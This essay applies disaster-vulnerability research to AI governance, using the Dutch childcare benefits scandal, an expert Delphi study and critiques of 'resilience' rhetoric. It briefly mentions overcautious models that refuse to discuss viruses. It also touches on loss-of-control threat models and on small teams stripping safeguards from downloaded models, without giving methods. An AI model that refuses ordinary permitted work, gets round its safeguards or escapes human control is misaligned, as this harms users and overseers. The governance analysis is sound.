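- Dynamic pressures are the processes that turn root causes into particular dangers, such as war, foreign debt or the rapid growth of a city.
- Unsafe conditions are what a visitor could have seen the day before the disaster, such as weak houses on a steep slope.

"Release" means easing the pressure by changing one of these stages, which people can do even when they can't stop the hazard.

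The same kind of process can belong to different stages. Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues explain in the book excerpt *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk* that the Spanish decided in 1521 to build what became Mexico City on the bed of a drained lake. That decision is a root cause of the city's earthquake losses, whereas the city's recent growth is a dynamic pressure.

Vulnerability also covers what happens after a disaster. A landslide can destroy a villa in a Los Angeles canyon or a shack above Rio de Janeiro. But the villa's owner chose to live there for the view, has insurance and can keep earning, while the family in the shack lives there to be near work and may lose its tools and clothes along with its home.

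Wisner and colleagues summarise this as R = H × V, where R is the risk of disaster, H the hazard and V the vulnerability. If either H or V is zero, so is the risk. They call it a "pseudo-equation", a convenient way to show how the three are related. In *Access to Resources and Coping in Adversity*, they describe the pressure and release model as an "organising framework". The model gives an investigator a list of places to look, but each link between a root cause and a collapsed house still needs its own evidence, because with hindsight people can find a root cause for anything.

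*At Risk* leaves out technological hazards because its purpose was to correct explanations that blame nature, though it acknowledges that vulnerability assessment is relevant to those hazards. The book's model traces only the causes of vulnerability. Applying the model to AI requires an investigator to also trace the decisions behind the AI system, because people make that hazard too.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

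In 2005 the Dutch parliament created an allowance that paid part of parents' childcare costs if their income was low enough. Parents had to pay the rest and prove with bank statements that they had done so. The tax authority paid the allowance in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and checked the details later. The fullest account in English is the *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law. It draws mainly on a Dutch parliamentary inquiry.

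When the authority revised an allowance, the law made the parent liable for "the entire amount of the recovery". Officials took this to mean that a parent who could not prove her full contribution had to repay the whole allowance. Suppose a mother received €10,000 for a year and should have paid €1,000 herself, but could prove only €900. Under a proportional rule she would repay a tenth of the allowance, or €1,000. The officials would demand all €10,000. They could go back five years, so the same €100 gap each year would cost her €50,000. Some real families had received about €30,000 a year.

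In 2013 it emerged that a criminal gang had brought people to the Netherlands to register as residents, claim benefits and go home again. The gang had claimed housing and healthcare subsidies, not childcare allowance. But politicians and the public wanted a tough response, and the tax authority set up an anti-fraud team that also pursued childcare allowance claims. The team assumed that 80 per cent of the recipients it looked at were "bad" and 20 per cent "good". In its best-known case, it investigated a childminding agency, and officials stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents who used the agency. Officials eventually found no fraud.

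The authority also used a risk-scoring model to choose applications for closer checks. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, and citizenship was one of its many indicators. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that using citizenship this way was discriminatory and broke European privacy law.

Parents had little chance of correcting a mistake. They could complain only to a telephone call centre, where staff apparently had internal instructions from 2013 not to help them. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax authority appealed to the Council of State, whose judges upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. (The Council also advises on draft laws, and in 2005 its advisers had warned against passing this one without a hardship clause. Parliament added a clause too narrow to be of use.) The judges began to require proportionality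 before parliament had changed the rule, which suggests that the judges and the tax authority could have read it more leniently all along.

Between 2012 and 2019, the authority labelled some 25,000 to 35,000 people as guilty of malice or gross negligence. In 94 per cent of these cases the label was unjustified, because officials had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded their reasons or had not told the parents those reasons. Verfassungsblog (2021), a site on constitutional law, describes severe financial, psychological and physical problems in thousands of families.

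The pressure and release model arranges these facts as follows. The sorting is open to argument, especially for the root causes.

| Part of the model | In the Dutch affair | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Root causes | Families with little money depended on advances they could not repay, and officials treated foreign origin as a sign of risk | Parliament and successive governments |
| Dynamic pressures | The 2013 scandal and the demand for toughness that followed | Ministers and members of parliament |
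| Unsafe conditions | All-or-nothing repayment, no usable hardship clause and weak appeals | Parliament, the tax authority and the Council of State |
| Hazard | The scoring model and the anti-fraud team, which set off demands for money | The tax authority and the finance ministry |

In an earthquake, the ground supplies the hazard and people supply the vulnerability. Here the Dutch state supplied nearly all of both.

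### What an audit of the model would miss

An auditor who examined only the scoring model would have found that it used citizenship, which was a serious wrong in itself. Suppose the model picked 1,000 families a year, most of them foreign, and 300 of the 1,000 could not document some small payment. An engineer then corrects the model so that it still picks 1,000 families, but picks Dutch and foreign families at the same rate. If both groups are equally likely to lack paperwork, 300 families still owe €10,000 each, so the total debt of €3 million is spread more fairly but not reduced.

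If each family's gap was a tenth of what it had to repay, a proportional repayment rule would have cut the €3 million to about €300,000. But foreign families would still have paid more than their share. The Dutch needed to fix both the repayment rule and the unequal burden on foreign families, and an audit of the model could have led them only to the second problem.

The auditor would also have missed the anti-fraud team's 80/20 assumption, since it was a belief held by people, and might have missed a flaw in the training examples. Officials treated minor discrepancies as fraud, and if the model's "incorrect" applications came from such decisions, it was learning to find parents who made minor mistakes in their paperwork.

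A software auditor has no reason to collect old warnings either, but these matter most for accountability because they establish who knew what, and when. The advisers gave their warning in 2005. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and the tax authority's chief legal adviser wrote an internal memo describing serious problems. Parliament did not get the full memo until December 2020.

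The drawback of following causes this far is that the list of people who contributed grows until it includes almost everyone. The press release *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (Council of Europe, 2021) called the failings "serious and systemic" and said they involved all branches of government. The Venice Commission declined to establish which failing had caused what. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and led the next government.

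### Forensic investigation

Disaster researchers have turned this kind of analysis into a procedure. In *Forensic Investigations of Disasters (FORIN)*, Oliver-Smith, Alcántara-Ayala and colleagues (2016) use "forensic" to mean a search for root causes. They write that avoiding the question of causal responsibility would be "a dereliction of both scientific and legal obligation", though they don't set out to find culprits.

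In a forensic investigation, researchers first describe what set off the disaster, who and what was in its path, how losses differed between groups, and which laws and institutions were supposed to protect people. They look for anomalies, such as a less exposed district that suffered more. Then they ask why those conditions existed. "The hospital fell because the builder ignored the code" is only a description. The explanation might be that inspectors took bribes, that the city had no trained inspectors, or that enforcing the code would have hurt somebody's business.

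Oliver-Smith and colleagues suggest four ways to investigate the causes of disasters. Researchers can trace one place's history, compare places that the same hazard struck, combine many case studies, or imagine a future disaster. AI regulators could use the last method before they approve a system.

The guide also discusses the trial that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted seven experts of manslaughter for giving the public misleading information about the danger. Courts later acquitted six of them and reduced the seventh's sentence. The trial dealt with what officials had said shortly before the earthquake, which is a fair question, but it could not explain why so many houses in the town were weak. A forensic investigation also covers the preceding decades.

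An ordinary incident report on the bank's chatbot would state that it gave false information about a mortgage and a customer lost her house, and might name the developer and the bank. A forensic report would add how many other customers got the same answer and why most were unharmed. Perhaps they had a solicitor in the family, or noticed the error because they had borrowed before. It would record what happened when the customer complained and whether anyone at the bank had objected to closing the helpline. It would also examine why the bank was free to use an untested system for such advice. The customers who spotted the error are near misses, and an investigator would learn more from them about what protects people than from another copy of the wrong answer.

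Few institutions are ready for this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) puts readiness at about one-quarter for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and at around 40 per cent for responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards. Forensic work is also slow and expensive, as Oliver-Smith and colleagues admit. A regulator could require a short description of every serious incident, including who suffered and how they recovered, and save full investigations for a few cases a year. Choosing those cases by press coverage would repeat the bias of today's incident databases, so at least some should be small, recurring failures.

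### Boring apocalypses

Researchers who study existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, have borrowed the vocabulary too. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) argues that the field has concentrated on spectacular hazards, such as a hostile superintelligence, and neglected slower routes to the same outcome. The paper treats existential risk as the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The 2024 reprint distinguishes the first two by saying that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die".

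Vulnerability research draws attention to AI systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Surveillance AI might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian government find its opponents. It might expose nuclear weapons that a country thought were hidden, which would make deterrence less stable. Job losses, cyberattacks and propaganda could together leave governments too distrusted to cooperate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) takes up this idea and examines indirect paths to catastrophe from AI that already exists or soon will.

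Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Others result from omission, negligence or intention. A world without a defence against asteroids is vulnerable by omission, and an intelligence service that finds a hole in critical software and keeps it secret creates a vulnerability on purpose. These categories could help with accountability because they connect a weakness to somebody's conduct. But the researchers apply them loosely. Their examples of negligence include public distrust of the authorities and social norms that favour large families, where it is hard to say who was negligent.

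Some vulnerability researchers warn that a simple technical fix can do harm by giving politicians an excuse to do nothing more. A government might pay for AI safety research, announce that it has dealt with the problem and leave its power grid as fragile as before. A sturdier grid could also become an excuse, if the government then left AI developers alone.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a whole society as being in a "state of vulnerability" to losing control of AI, and argues that some catalyst will very probably turn this state into an actual loss of control unless people keep preventing it. This comes close to claiming that loss of control is inevitable, even though it calls for constant effort to prevent it. It also leaves out the most useful part of the disaster researchers' idea, which was to ask why one family was more vulnerable than the family next door. A condition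 shared by everyone can't explain that difference.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the most practical application of vulnerability research to AI governance so far. It divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Measures at the first two steps change which capabilities exist and who has them. Adaptation means reducing the damage at the last three steps, taking the capabilities and their spread as given.

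Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. Avoidance makes the attack harder or riskier to attempt, for instance by keeping staff contact details off the internet or making punishment more certain. Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, through training, warning tools and limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy reduces the damage after it succeeds.

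Modest measures at each step can together greatly reduce losses. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year, 10 per cent succeed, and each success costs $100,000, for a total of $10 million. If avoidance halves the number of attacks, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, the total falls to 500 × 0.05 × $50,000, or $1.25 million, an eighth of the original loss, without any change to the AI. This calculation holds only if the measures don't interfere with one another and attackers don't adapt.

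Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's ability to keep making such changes. They take their model from climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and build sea walls. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI.

### Whom 272 experts judged vulnerable

The June 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues is the largest attempt to find out who experts think is vulnerable to AI and who should act. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

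Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, the experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on vulnerability and responsibility. The researchers set a strict rule for consensus. For example, if 100 people answered and the median was 5, at least 90 had to choose 4 or 5, and more than 60 had to choose 5.

AI users and "affected stakeholders" (people whom AI affects whether or not they use it) had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks. But affected stakeholders had a median responsibility score of only 2 or 3 for most risks. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 or 5 for responsibility and usually 3 or 4 for vulnerability, since they can lose money and reputation but rarely suffer the harm directly. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. The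 companies that supply computing power and data scored lowest for vulnerability, with a median of 2 for most risks.

The experts also rated 14 sectors of the economy. Information, finance and national security were the most vulnerable, and healthcare scored 4 for privacy, discrimination and overreliance. Even hotels and farming scored 2 or 3, so the researchers conclude that nearly every sector is vulnerable.

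These experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations carried on as usual, meaning, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For dangerous capabilities the figure was 21.5 per cent, falling to 12 per cent if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. Specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than most. But the difference between the two scenarios suggests the experts thought the decisions of governments and companies would matter a great deal.

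The study's definition of vulnerability combines how much an actor depends on AI with how badly a failure would hurt it. Disaster researchers keep exposure separate from vulnerability. A rich lawyer and a refugee who use the same chatbot could both raise the score for "AI users" simply because they use AI. The study therefore can't show which users most need protection, which is the first question a vulnerability researcher would ask.

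The responsibility scores have a different weakness. Because they mix the power to address a risk with the duty to do so, an actor could score highly for being powerful without having done anything wrong. Saeri and colleagues add that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data won't settle. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but did not influence the analysis. (A bank might well prefer to hear that developers are the most responsible, though the experts also gave organisations that deploy AI moderate to high responsibility for many risks.)

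The researchers warn of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share a responsibility and none fulfils it. They want developers and governments to keep the main responsibility and everyone else to add further layers of protection. One expert objected to giving affected people more responsibility because this "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

### Stop calling people resilient

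After Hurricane Katrina and the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, posters in New Orleans quoted a local lawyer, Tracie Washington, who wanted people to stop calling her resilient. She said that every time they called her that, it meant they could do something else to her.

Many disaster researchers share her suspicion. Oliver-Smith and colleagues note that the concept of resilience has many critics, some of whom think it distracts from root causes. They also describe how companies profit from creating disaster risk and then transfer that risk to the public, and how governments gain more votes by responding to disasters than by preventing them. *At Risk* argues that those in power often prefer technical measures because changing social conditions usually means changing who has power. Praising victims for their resilience requires even less of those in power than technical measures do.

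A developer could use the same language to describe its customers as vulnerable, while funding a course in "AI literacy" and releasing a model it knows to be unreliable. If a customer then believed a false answer, the developer could cite the course as evidence that she should have known better. This would shift the developer's duty to the customer, even if everything it said about vulnerability were true.

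Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that responsibility for AI harms is already shifting to users. They cite the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", which leaves checking to the user, although chatbots are designed to sound confident. Makers of companion apps remind users that the companion isn't real instead of keeping teenagers out. Even AI's energy use has been treated as a question of users' politeness, with calculations of what it costs to thank a chatbot.

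Maitra and colleagues accept that users have some responsibility, and that lawyers who cite invented cases deserve their penalties. But they argue that public debate can cover only so much, so law gets less attention when people talk about individual virtue. Their evidence comes from debates about climate change, and nobody seems to have tested the claim for AI. They also weaken their case by calling misinformation "a seemingly unavoidable byproduct" of how language models work. A company could quote that in its defence, and models differ widely in how often they guess, which is evidence against the claim that misinformation is unavoidable.

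In 2026 Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked hundreds of experts how people could become resilient to AI. The centre assumed that AI would play a much larger role in daily life, and asked which emotional and ethical capacities "we" must cultivate and which coping strategies to teach. Many of the essays in *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, a chapter of the resulting report, challenge that emphasis. Stefaan Verhulst, a data policy specialist, writes that earlier debates about digital well-being wrongly treated it as a matter of lifestyle, and asked people to resist products that companies had designed to be hard to resist.

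Fernando Barrio, who teaches business and law in London, argues that resilience has to be institutional, legal and collective. In his view, people who can only adjust to a system are coping with it, and resilience requires being able to question the system and refuse its unjust results. The Dutch parents could cope by keeping every receipt, but they had no effective way to refuse the demand. "If AI is treated as destiny," Barrio writes, "resilience will shrink". A company would find it hard to misuse his definition, because it gives people power over the company. But others can use the word without that meaning, and a minister who promises "resilience" may mean the literacy course.

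### When a capability has already spread

Adaptation is still necessary. Rules about future models won't take away a voice-cloning model that criminals have already downloaded. A bank that still accepts a customer's voice as proof of identity leaves that customer exposed, whoever built the model.

Bernardi and colleagues expect this problem to grow because copying a capability keeps getting cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, models from 29 organisations had been trained with more computing power than GPT-3 was. Small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Meta's Llama leaked a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. Controls can also block good uses, since a model that refuses to discuss viruses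 is less useful to a medical student.

Adaptation can be a job for companies and governments, not just individuals, and most of the examples Bernardi and colleagues give are of this kind. They also point out that Britain reduced pedestrian deaths partly through speed limits and road safety campaigns, and not only because pedestrians became more careful.

The danger is that people take the spread of a capability as given. A hospital planning next year's defences can sensibly do so, but a developer about to publish a model can't, because it is deciding whether the model will spread. Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation would let society benefit more from openly released models. That may be right, but the people who pay for the defences may not be those who profit. Suppose a release earns its developer $50 million, benefits other people by $20 million and forces hospitals and banks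 to spend $80 million on protection. Society loses $10 million, but the developer will go ahead unless it has to pay enough of the cost. If the release benefited other people by $100 million instead, it would be worthwhile, and the public could reasonably share the cost.

A request to adapt can therefore be an excuse, depending on who makes it and what they could still do themselves. For example, a fire brigade can ask people to fit smoke alarms, but if the request comes from a company that sells faulty heaters, people are entitled to ask the company about its heaters.

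### Measures for both duties

The people who create an AI hazard have a duty to reduce it, and the people who run the institutions around it have a duty to make others less vulnerable to it. The measures below assign each task to someone who can perform it, so that nobody can cite one duty as an excuse for neglecting the other.

| Measure | Responsible actor | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model on the uses where mistakes hurt most, then fix, restrict or withhold it if it fails | The developer | Hazard |
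| Before offering a model for download, publish the defences that others will need and help pay for them | The developer, under government rules | Hazard and vulnerability |
| Before using AI for benefits, loans or healthcare, find out who could not absorb a mistake | The deployer | Exposure and vulnerability |
| Limit what one error can cost a person, and provide a hardship clause | The legislature | Vulnerability |
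| Let people speak to someone with the power to correct a decision, and collect no money during an appeal | The deployer, with an ombudsman to check | Vulnerability |
| Strengthen the computer systems of hospitals and utilities | Their operators, with government money where they can't afford it | Vulnerability |
| Investigate selected failures back to their root causes and publish the results | An independent public body | Both, in future cases |
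| Answer serious internal warnings in writing by a deadline | The chief executive or minister | Both |

Some of these measures have drawbacks. When the Dutch parliament was drafting its law, the Council for the Judiciary warned that a hardship clause could lead to frequent appeals. It probably would have, but many parents appealed without one, and a clause would have given judges a clear reason to help them. Making developers pay for defences could favour the largest companies, so a government might base the charge on how widely a model is used and how dangerous it is.

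A more serious risk is that deployers who find out which people could not absorb a mistake might use that information against them. A bank that knows which of its customers are vulnerable might use its chatbot more carefully, or it might stop lending to them. The Dutch tax authority had a lot of information about the families it investigated and used some of it against them. The law should therefore let a deployer use such an assessment to change the system or to offer more help, but not to turn people away.

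The deadline for answering warnings is the cheapest measure and would be easy to enforce. A chief executive could reply to an engineer's warning by fixing the fault, accepting the risk and giving reasons, or explaining why the engineer is mistaken. The warning and the reply would go to the regulator together. This rule would have required the Dutch finance ministry to answer its legal adviser's memo in 2017, more than three years before parliament saw the full text.
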